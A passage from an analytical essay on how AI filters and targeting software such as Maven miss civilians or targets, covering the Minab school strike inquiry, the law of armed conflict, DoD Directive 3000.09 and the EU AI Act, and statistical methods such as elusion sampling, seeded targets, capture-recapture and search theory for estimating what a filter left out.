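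A shortage of skilled people may have mattered as much as a shortage of time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

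The record therefore supports a limited version of the speed explanation. Commanders attacked before their staff had properly checked old entries, and software helped them attack on a scale that made thorough checking harder. The record does not show that Maven's speed forced them to skip a check. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew the list needed more work and decided to go ahead.

### The unpublished investigation

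Soon after the strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked in a letter of 12 March whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier.

The later questions dealt more directly with omission. On 24 July Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked how analysts can formally report doubts about a target and what review must follow. He also asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after an analyst raised concerns. He gave the Pentagon until 14 August to answer.

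An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigative report in April, but Central Command kept it for further review. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that by early July the military had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace this stage, while another source said both could have been done at the same time.

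Cohen's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. Some of that information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid similar mistakes. If so, the response repeated part of the original failure, because the people choosing targets again could not see useful evidence that already existed. Secrecy may protect an investigation from interference, but it does not explain why commanders could not receive a short list of the faults already found.

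The Associated Press notes that the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the Minab findings until after the November midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

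### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

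The Los Angeles Times reported that some targeting experts also want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps. If a map shows a school at the coordinates of a supposed naval building, the software would send the target to a person for review. The Minab school had had an online presence for years, so a check that also searched the web would have had a good chance of finding it.

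These changes do address omission, because they search for evidence missing from the target file. But they are also filters, and they can miss things too. A public map may not show a new shelter, a village clinic or a school that has moved. Such places are less likely to appear in other public sources, so adding more websites may not help much. An enemy could also mark a base as a school, which would give officers a reason to distrust correct flags.

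The benefit depends on what officers do when no flag appears. Suppose a list contains ten civilian buildings. A map check finds seven of them, while careful vetting by people would find nine. If officers use the map check in place of vetting, they miss three buildings instead of one. If they use both, and the methods fail independently, they miss 0.3 on average. In practice the figure would be higher, because a building without a sign, a website or a playground is hard for both the software and the analysts to recognise.

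Better warnings would not have been enough in Minab if commanders bypassed the ones they already had. A warning that identifies the conflicting evidence, such as "a public map shows a school here", should be harder to dismiss than a notice that the intelligence is old. But commanders under pressure could still dismiss it unless the strike has to wait until someone resolves the discrepancy. The reported changes strengthen the review procedures, but it is unclear from the published summaries whether vetting is now compulsory or who can waive it.

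Maven also cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a school that MIDB lists as a naval building, someone still has to change the entry, and until then anyone who uses MIDB without Maven will see the old label. Part of the 2019 problem therefore remains, since an analyst can still recognise an error in one system while it remains in another.

The military could make old entries expire unless someone confirms them with recent images. That would make a missing update visible, because the target would disappear from the strike list. But Kaine's letter says the school "continued to be revalidated" after the analyst's warning, so a renewal requirement could become a formality. To prevent this, reviewers would need to record the date of the image they used and what they saw at each building, including any sign of civilian use.

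## What law and military policy require

A rule that only requires a person to review a filter's output does little about what the filter misses. To reduce misses, a rule would have to require someone to find out what the filter leaves out. The law of armed conflict comes closest to requiring this, although governments agreed on its main text in 1977, long before such software existed. The US directive on autonomous weapons and the European Union's AI Act cover software in much more detail, but they don't apply to many filters.

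### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the article as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. Rule 16 of the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law contains the same duty.

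Planners must verify that a target is not civilian, so they need to look for signs of civilian life. A detector that searches video for weapons and military vehicles doesn't look for those signs, so it can work perfectly and still fail to flag a playground.

Lawyers can argue either way about whether a commander who relies on an incomplete feed has met this duty. In defence, the commander can point to the word "feasible", which many states take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Nobody can watch 1,000 hours of video before an attack that must happen within the hour, so a filter that finds most of the civilians may protect them better than a hurried look at a small part of the video. According to Just Security, the United States also accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, because commanders can act only on the information they have.

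A military decides what information its commanders have. If an incomplete feed always excused their mistakes, a military could improve its legal position by buying a worse filter. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. But the committee opposed holding senior leaders criminally responsible for the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, because another agency had given them wrong information. On that view, a leader who trusts a bad system may escape punishment even though the military was required to build a good one.

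More precautions are also feasible when there is more time. Just Security argues that planners could hardly have done everything feasible if they relied on years-old data about a fixed building whose civilian use was visible in public satellite images. By the same reasoning, a drone crew with 20 seconds to react may rely on a filter in a way that planners with three weeks may not. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout planning, so the duty arguably covers the choice of a filter and its threshold as well as the final approval.

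As in the search for the hiker, the meaning of an empty screen depends on the filter's recall. A commander who does not know how often the filter would have shown families living in a compound cannot judge whether it is reasonable to believe the compound is empty. Article 57 therefore gives militaries good reason to measure a filter's recall for civilians wherever they can. But the treaty does not mention recall, and a government could dispute this reading.

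### Punishing someone for a miss

An attack can violate Article 57 without being a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge, and an officer who believes a school is a naval building does not intend to attack a school. According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law is more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and at least negligently failed to perform it.

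That charge is a better fit when an analyst was responsible for updating a database entry than when a filter missed something. If no order requires anyone to measure what a filter misses, prosecutors will struggle to show that a particular officer neglected to do so. According to Just Security, the offence applies only to uniformed service members, so it would not cover a contractor who set the threshold. An explicit duty to test for misses would therefore be useful even if Article 57 already implies one.

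American targeting doctrine contains part of such a duty. It requires current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so officers should look beyond a single feed and not simply accept a label they find in a database. But if one display combines ten sources and shows only the highest-ranked items from each, an officer could consult all ten and still see very little of what they contain.

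### Which systems Directive 3000.09 covers

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, March 2026).

Another update was due in early September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to produce it and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The provisions below come from the 2023 text, which the update may have changed.

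An autonomous weapon system, as the directive defines it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find potential targets, cue the operator to them and rank the selected ones. The directive covers both, but excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. The same detector can therefore fall inside or outside it:

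| System | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| An armed drone that selects and attacks targets by itself | Covered, and usually needs approval from senior officials |
| An armed drone whose detector cues a pilot, who selects the target | Covered, but needs no senior approval under the directive |
| An unarmed surveillance drone with the same detector | Excluded |
| Software like Maven that suggests and ranks targets for a headquarters | Probably excluded |

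The last entry is debatable. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes a weapon's related equipment. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is related equipment, especially if it sends coordinates directly to a weapon. That argument is harder to make for software that only advises a staff and serves many weapons and other purposes.

### What the directive requires of covered systems

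Covered systems must be tested realistically, and the armed services must monitor whether changes in a system or its surroundings require new tests. Under these provisions, a tester could measure how many civilians a detector misses in dust or at dusk. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require rigorous testing of AI inside covered weapons, but it sets no minimum recall and does not require testers to report the recall they measure.

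The display must also give operators "transparent feedback on system status". A light that shows the detector is running might satisfy this requirement even if fog is making the detector miss every target.

A detector's miss could count as a "failure", which the directive defines broadly enough to include any loss of intended function. But the Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level. These are attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. If a detector misses a child beside a military vehicle and the pilot fires, the attack could fit that definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a case like Minab, where a commander deliberately attacks a building because a file wrongly describes it as military. The commander is wrong about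 what the building is, but the missile hits the building the commander intended to hit.

Some analysts want the directive to cover targeting software explicitly. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still read the directive as covering only drones and munitions, although software increasingly combines sensor feeds and selects targets. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The paper says this definition would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

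If an officer approves every strike, a filter does not select and engage targets by itself, so the proposed definition would not cover it. Yet something the filter misses could still lead to a kill. To cover such a filter, the new directive would have to include software that shapes a human decision.

The White House memorandum covers advisory tools because it applies to AI throughout the national security agencies. It requires testing and defines robustness to include performance outside a system's intended operating conditions. Officials had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. Those methods could require recall figures for difficult conditions, but the White House allows officials to classify the methods, so the public might never learn whether they do.

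### The EU rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the Act calls automation bias. It specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

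These powers work better against false alarms than against misses. A search leader can disregard a box that the software draws around a boulder, but when the software fails to mark something, the leader has no output to reverse. Understanding the detector's limits would help, but only if someone has measured them.

Some of the Act's strictest safeguards also apply only to what the software flags. Suppose cameras use face recognition to look for a missing child in a crowd. In general, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but nobody has to check the faces that the software did not flag. The Act requires such systems to log the images that produced a match, but not the other images.

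Article 12 requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. Operators must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs are separate from the sensor data, so a drone operator might comply by keeping times and confidence scores while deleting the video.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and the measures used. The Act does not require recall to be one of these measures, so the supplier of the invented search filter, which found 40 of 50 people, could truthfully advertise that it classified 98.3% of photographs correctly. Other provisions are more useful. The instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, which for a person detector should include darkness. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also reduce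 the risk that biased outputs shape its later inputs, as happens when a filter learns only from images it has sent.

Article 72 comes closest to requiring a search for misses. It makes suppliers collect and analyse data on how their systems perform over each system's lifetime. But a supplier that relies on user complaints will hear about boulders marked as hikers and seldom about hikers whom nobody saw.

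### Rescue software and the 2027 date

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU country's army could therefore use software like Maven without following Article 14. If a company sells the same drone detector to an army and a mountain rescue service, the exclusion covers only the military use.

Civilian emergency software is not automatically high-risk either. The relevant category covers systems that classify emergency calls, triage patients, or dispatch first responders and set priorities among them. It probably includes software that ranks flooded streets to help a coordinator decide where to send boats first. It is less clear whether it includes a detector that helps a team already on the mountain search photographs, and the search for Ivaldo's body ten months after he disappeared is hard to call an emergency dispatch.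 A damage map used only to claim reimbursement would probably fall outside the category, though software that assesses who qualifies for public aid could fall under a different one.

A supplier may also argue that its filter only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. This argument should be hard to defend if the filter determines which streets the coordinator sees.

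None of these high-risk obligations apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency dispatch, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment mainly moves deadlines and clarifies supervision, and keeps the Act's general approach, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. Rescue services that buy software before December 2027 can still write these requirements into their contracts.

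### Patriot and Aegis

Organisations that follow the same rules can use similar software very differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without human input in their most automatic mode.

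Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Training relied on rote drills and taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people aboard allied aircraft. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target, so human approval did not work as an independent check.

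The Navy gave people a larger role in Aegis. Several sailors work on identifying an aircraft, even when the system could do it automatically, and training material warns them that equipment may fail. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

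Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can encourage or reduce automation bias, but that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. Their comparison supports the second point better than the first. It covers a handful of accidents, 15 years apart and in different kinds of combat, so it cannot show which service's approach is safer. In most of the accidents, people also misread or wrongly accepted information on a display, which is a different problem from information that never appears there.

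A 1991 Navy manual on Aegis is relevant to misses because it covers what crews should do when an aircraft does not answer an electronic request to identify itself. It warns that the equipment may be faulty and tells crews to send other aircraft to look. If time is short, however, they must assume that the aircraft is an enemy.

Aegis also has a Drop-Track function, which removes radar tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for false tracks, such as weather clutter. Kahn and colleagues mention it only in passing, but it is a filter in the sense used in these cases. Training sailors to question the identity of each aircraft on the screen would not help them notice one that Drop-Track had removed. They would need to know when the function was on, which criteria it used and how to restore the tracks.

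The study recommends qualification standards for users, and possibly requalification when a system changes. It gives the example of Tesla, which recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 to add warnings to its driver-assistance software, but delivered the change as an update with optional notes and no training. Updates can also change how well detectors work. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained RT-DETR on darker pictures, it found more people in the dark but fewer in many other conditions. A pilot who had learned the old version's weak points would need to learn the new ones.

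A written exam might not be enough, since the students Skitka tested missed events the aid didn't flag even after training that explained omission errors. Manzey and colleagues had more success when they let students experience a failure of the aid. A drone pilot could similarly make a practice flight over people the detector is known to miss, then watch the full video.

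## How to measure what a filter left out

The users of a filter can count its misses only by doing extra work. Lawyers, airport security agencies, ecologists and naval search planners have all had to estimate how much they failed to find, and search teams and armed forces can borrow their methods.

### Why checking the flagged items is not enough

In the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, the colour software received 18,759 frames, passed 5,234 to reviewers and dropped 13,525. The reviewers looked at every frame they received, which is enough to measure the software's precision. But *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking only what a filter passes cannot put any useful limit on the number of misses.

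The same 5,234 flagged frames could come from a search in which every dropped frame is empty or from one in which every dropped frame shows a person. Reviewers would see the same pictures in both cases. Any upper limit they calculate from those pictures must hold in both, so it cannot be lower than 13,525.

The team may have good reason to think the second version is absurd, but that reason must come from something other than the flagged frames, such as an earlier test of the software.

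### Sampling the discard pile

Companies in lawsuits often use software to pick out the relevant documents from millions. To test the software, lawyers check a random sample of what it rejected. They call this an elusion test, and Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a manual for such software, describes the result as the "error rate of the discard pile". With drone frames, the test has five steps:

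1. The team fixes the filter and its threshold.
2. It draws *n* frames at random from the *N* frames in the discard pile.
3. People examine the sample, ideally without knowing that the filter rejected these frames.
4. They count the frames that show a target, *k*.
5. They estimate the number of misses in the whole pile as *N* × *k*/*n*, and calculate an upper limit.

If the team in Japan had checked a random sample of 300 dropped frames and found nobody, it could have estimated how many people the filter had missed. If a share *q* of the dropped frames showed a person, the chance of drawing 300 empty frames would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so the team could be 95% confident that no more than about 135 of the 13,525 frames showed a person. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* frames shows nobody, the upper limit on *q* is 3/*n*. If one of the 300 frames had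 shown a person, the limit would have risen to about 210 frames.

A limit of 135 is little comfort when the target is one woman. To rule out *m* or more missed frames with 95% confidence, the team must check about *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)) frames and find nothing:

| Missed frames to rule out | Random frames to check | Hours at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 400 | 1.1 |
| 50 or more | 787 | 2.2 |
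| 10 or more | 3,502 | 9.7 |
| 1 or more | 12,849 | 35.7 |

Sampling therefore works for common omissions but fails for a lone person who appears in one frame. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that no valid audit can do much better, even if the auditors choose each frame after seeing the previous ones. Auditors who start with the frames that came closest to passing the filter might find that person sooner, but if they find nothing, they have no guarantee about the frames they haven't checked.

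Video avoids part of this problem because a person in view for ten seconds appears in 20 consecutive frames. If the software dropped all 20, a reviewer who opened every twentieth dropped frame in time order would be certain to open one of them. The reviewer would have to open 677 frames, which would take just under two hours. They would still have to recognise the person, and they could miss someone who was visible through the trees only briefly, between the chosen frames.

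### From a miss rate to recall

A filter can have poor recall even when the miss rate in its discard pile is low. In the hypothetical search with 10,000 photographs, 60 misses instead of 10 would halve recall but raise the discard pile's miss rate only from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a guide for lawyers, describes a judge who probably made this mistake. In a 2013 case about hip implants made by Biomet, the judge learned that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the documents rejected by a keyword search were relevant. He concluded that further review would find only a "comparatively modest number". Those percentages represented 85,800 to 207,480 documents, out of an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 relevant ones. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, the search had left out about 39% of the relevant documents.

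To estimate recall, the team also needs the number of targets that the filter found. If the filter found at least *F* targets and missed at most *M*, recall is at least *F*/(*F* + *M*). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a filter that flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Auditors find 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 flagged ones and none in a sample of 300 rejected ones. These results imply at least 4,983 relevant flagged sentences and at most 853 relevant rejected ones, so recall is at least 85% with 95% confidence. One relevant sentence in the second sample would lower this bound to 79%.

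In Japan, the reviewers found no missing person among the flagged frames, so *F* was zero. Sampling the discarded frames could not have shown that recall was above zero. At best, the team could have estimated recall for the searchers who appeared in the pictures.

The legal guide suggests that a keyword search should find ten relevant documents for every one it misses, a recall of 91%. It also advises lawyers to read the missed documents, because a few important ones can matter more than many duplicates. Similarly, an emergency manager should worry more about one missed hospital than about ten missed sheds.

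### What can go wrong with a sample

The people who check the sample make mistakes too. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. Junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the juniors had accepted. A document's relevance is more a matter of opinion than whether a picture shows a person, but people reviewing pictures can also disagree, for example about a pale shape under a tree.

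A team can adjust for targets that reviewers miss if it knows how often they miss them. If reviewers notice only 80% of the people in the sampled frames, the limit of 135 becomes 135 ÷ 0.8, or about 169. In practice reviewers may notice a smaller share, because targets in a discard pile are rare.

Random error also remains large unless the sample contains many targets. In the opioid review, the expert checked 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant ones. The AI tool had found 88% of them, but the 95% interval ran from 78% to 94%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used a language model to screen papers. To measure the model's errors, an engineer who had not seen its decisions screened a random sample and accepted 53 papers. The model had rejected two of them, a miss rate of 3.8%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 13%.

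Some lawyers have adopted a sample size of 2,399 documents without asking what it can show. A sample that size is enough to estimate the miss rate to within two percentage points, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) says this led to an "odd fixation" on the number. But in the Japanese discard pile, an error of two percentage points is 270 frames. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says sellers and commentators grossly exaggerate how accurately such samples measure recall.

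A team that lowers the threshold after finding misses needs a new sample to test the new setting. The old sample influenced the change, so the revised filter will tend to perform better on it than on other frames.

Despite these problems, elusion tests have a long record in the courts. The law firm Sidley describes a dispute over a patent for neck-worn fans in which an agreed order required one company to redo part of its search and run an elusion test. Armed forces and rescue teams could adopt the test cheaply wherever they keep the data their filters reject. If a satellite deletes what it does not send, its software must set aside the random sample first.

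### Seeded targets

Another method is to plant targets and count how many the filter finds. If it finds 30 of 40, its recall for those targets is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. If a hiker had a 30% chance of being in the area before the search, an empty screen would then lower that chance to between 6% and 15%. Narrowing the recall interval to five points either side would take almost 300 planted targets.

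What testers measure depends on where they plant the targets. If they paste pictures of people into the drone's video, they test the filter and the reviewers, but not the flight. If they lay 40 dummies on the mountain, they can follow each one through the whole chain. Suppose the drone photographs 36, its computer keeps pictures of 34, the filter flags 30 and the reviewers report 27. The testers then know they lost four dummies to the flight plan, two to deletion, four to the filter and three to the reviewers.

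Airports have used seeds for years. Their X-ray machines project a stored image of a weapon onto the image of a real bag and record whether the screener reports it. The projected weapons also give screeners feedback and more frequent targets, which should help them stay alert. Under European Union rules, many airports must retrain screeners who find too few of the projected weapons. The system tests the screener, so an airport that wanted to test detection software would have to insert the weapon before the software analysed the image.

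Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats from a European airport. After correcting for the larger share of missed images in their sample, they found that 34% looked wrong in some way. Some weapons appeared to pass through a shoe or float in mid-air, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. Of the images that showed loose items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with 8% of those that showed a bag.

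Such flaws can inflate the score, because screeners may learn to spot the forgery instead of the weapon. A detector can do the same if pasted figures have sharper edges than their surroundings. Suppose a rescue team plants 20 people in bright vests and 20 in muddy clothes, and the filter finds 19 of the first group and 11 of the second. Overall recall is 75%, but it is only 55% for a hiker in muddy clothes. Seeds that are harder to find than real targets make the score too low.

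Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the projected images still serve their purpose because two-thirds looked realistic. That is a fair conclusion about keeping screeners attentive, but it is weaker support for using the airport's 88% hit rate to estimate how many real weapons screeners would find.

### When people recognise the test

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes tests in which people carried prohibited items through American airport checkpoints. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) usually ran the tests. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials suspected that screeners had recognised some of the local testers. One smaller airport had trouble finding testers its staff did not know.

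The TSA had switched off the projected images on some new machines because of incompatible software, and in 2013 almost 14% of airports sent in no results. A national average would not have reflected how screeners at those airports performed.

In another series of tests, federal investigators got potential weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. This result is compatible with the 88% hit rate in Europe because the investigators tested whole checkpoints, including body searches. One of them had a fake bomb taped to his back, which no test of baggage images would cover. A good score on one part of a system can therefore be weak evidence about the rest.

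Testers must also keep changing their methods. The TSA's page *Covert Testing* says that when officers begin to recognise the tests consistently, the testers start again with harder ones. Tests of detectors must change too, because a developer who repeatedly adjusts a detector to find the same 40 dummies will eventually have one that is good at finding those dummies but not necessarily anything else.

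Testers can broaden a test by making variants of real targets, such as darker or blurrier copies. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe how to count the targets for which the filter misses at least one variant. If it misses none of the variants of 300 randomly chosen targets, then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of all targets have a variant it would miss. This guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the testers chose, so testing with darker pictures of people would not show that the filter ignores backpacks.

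Armed forces could use seeds to test how they vet targets, for example by adding files on former barracks that are now schools to an exercise. They should not do this in a live operation, where a fake target could lead to a real attack. A rescue team takes a similar but smaller risk, since a dummy that nobody identifies in time could draw searchers away from the missing person.

### Two independent searches

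Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. A search team can do the same with two independent searches of the same area. Suppose that after a flood one search finds 60 stranded vehicles, another finds 50, and 40 vehicles appear in both searches.

The second search works as a test of the first. The first search found 40 of the second's 50 vehicles, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the vehicles, its 60 finds imply a total of 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. The general formula for the total is

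*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each search found and *m* is the number they share. The two searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different vehicles, so they both missed about five. With such small numbers, the total could plausibly be anything from 70 to 81.

The method needs no planted targets and no random sample, but it depends on the two searches failing independently. Suppose another 25 vehicles are under trees where neither search can detect them. The lists and the estimate of 75 would stay the same, but the true total would be 100, and the searches would have missed 30 vehicles instead of five.

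A partial blind spot also makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 50 vehicles in the open, where each search finds 90%, and 50 under trees, where each finds 10%. On average, each search finds 50 vehicles, and 41 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 61, which implies that about two vehicles were missed by both searches, when the actual number is 41. The overlap is so large because both searches are good at finding the same vehicles.

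If the team makes separate estimates for open ground and for trees, the average counts give the correct figure of 50 vehicles in each. But under the trees, the number of vehicles found by both searches averages only half a vehicle, so an estimate from any single pair of searches would be very unreliable there. Two searches that fail for different reasons, such as a thermal camera and a ground team, are a better choice than two detectors trained on the same photographs.

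The teams also must not share their results until both have finished. If the second team visits the places the first one marked, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, and if it avoids them, the estimate will be too high. Someone then has to decide which finds are the same vehicle, and an error of a few metres in the recorded positions can make the count wrong.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to documents. Chao's estimator uses the number of items found exactly once, *f*₁, and exactly twice, *f*₂, in repeated searches. In its simplest form, it estimates the number still missing as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). If 12 items turned up once and 18 turned up twice, about four are missing. In simulations, a cautious version helped reviewers decide when to stop and reached recall similar to that of earlier methods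 with less work. But the formula tends to underestimate the number missing when some items are harder to find than others, and it cannot detect items that no search could find.

None of these estimates helps with a lone missing hiker. Until someone finds her, both lists are empty, so there is no overlap to count.

### Search theory

For a single target, planners can instead calculate how likely the search was to succeed. The American mathematician Bernard Koopman developed the theory for the US Navy during the Second World War. *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025) sets out his basic argument. In each short period Δ*t*, a searcher has a small chance *η*Δ*t* of detecting the target. The chance of still not having found it is therefore multiplied by 1 − *η*Δ*t* in each period. Over many short periods, this product becomes an exponential, and the probability of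 detection is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*C*).

For an area search, coverage is usually *C* = *WL*/*A*, where *W* is the effective width of the strip searched, *L* is the distance travelled, and *A* is the area. If a drone's camera sees a strip 80 metres wide and the filter finds half the people in it, *W* is 40 metres.

If the drone flies 50 km over an area of two square kilometres, the coverage is 0.04 × 50 ÷ 2 = 1, which gives a 63% chance of finding a hiker who is there. Doubling the distance raises this to 86%. If darkness cuts the filter's recall from 50% to 10%, the effective width shrinks from 40 metres to eight, and the original flight has only an 18% chance of finding the hiker, even though its path looks the same on a map.

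The formula assumes that the drone's paths fall at random over the area, and a regular pattern can do better. In this example the camera's strip covers the ground twice, and two independent looks with a recall of 50% would find the hiker 75% of the time. But looks at the same person are rarely independent, so planners still have to judge how much the second look adds.

### Where to search after finding nothing

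Suppose the hiker has a 60% chance of being in the north valley and a 40% chance of being in the south valley. One flight over either has a 63% chance of finding her if she is there. The leader sends the drone north and it finds nothing. Her chance of being in the north valley falls to

0.60 × 0.37 ÷ (0.60 × 0.37 + 0.40) = 36%,

and the south valley rises to 64%, so the next flight should go south. If that also finds nothing, the chances return to 60% and 40%, and the drone goes north again.

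In general, planners divide the area into cells and choose the hours *z* for each cell *j* to maximise Σ *p*(*j*)*b*(*z*), where *p*(*j*) is the chance that the target is in the cell and *b*(*z*) is the chance of finding it in *z* hours if it is there. Koopman showed that if a search fails and more time becomes available, planners who update their map and continue do as well as if they had known the total time from the beginning. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020) explains this result and applies the theory to the missing airliner MH370.

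The US Coast Guard's planning software uses this approach, and Stone and colleagues adapted it for the Air France search. They guarded against trusting past searches too much. Because manufacturers' figures tend to be optimistic, they assumed that no sensor had more than a 90% chance of detecting its target. They also thought it odd that aircraft had found no debris for almost six days, so they assigned a 70% probability that this part of the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. A cell therefore kept at least 70% of its weight after those flights, however thoroughly the aircraft had covered it.

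They believe the discovery came up to a year late because planners did not use such methods in 2010. That is plausible, though they were assessing their own work.

The calculation depends on the planners' beliefs, which may be wrong. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) points out that an optimal plan maximises the chance of success calculated from the planners' own map, and the true chance may be different. Giving a cell zero probability is especially dangerous, because it stays at zero after every update. If the searchers in Japan had used such a map and put all the probability on the trail where Wu-Murad's family thought she was, no number of failed flights would have moved the search to the other trail. Planners can avoid this by reserving some probability, perhaps 10%, for "somewhere else", which then rises with each failed flight.

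### Logs and maps of unsearched areas

Misses are easier to count if the software records what it dropped. A useful log lists each rejected item's time, place, score, threshold and software version, where the original is stored, and why the software rejected it. The software used in Japan dropped some frames because it found nothing unusual and others because it found more than four unusual groups of pixels. With a log of reasons, reviewers could have sampled the two kinds separately and examined the cluttered frames more closely.

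Researchers who use AI to screen studies have started to keep such records. *Beyond Passing Tests* archived its prompts, model versions, dates and raw outputs. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a checklist for such work, includes the share of relevant studies lost ("Lost Evidence") and the share of items for which the model gave no valid answer. A drone team could likewise report how many frames its software failed to process, so nobody counts them as empty.

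Logs require almost no attention during a search because nobody has to read them until a question arises, but for the same reason they do little to help a pilot at the time. A log also contains only the software's output, so a missed hiker appears as one more low score among 13,525.

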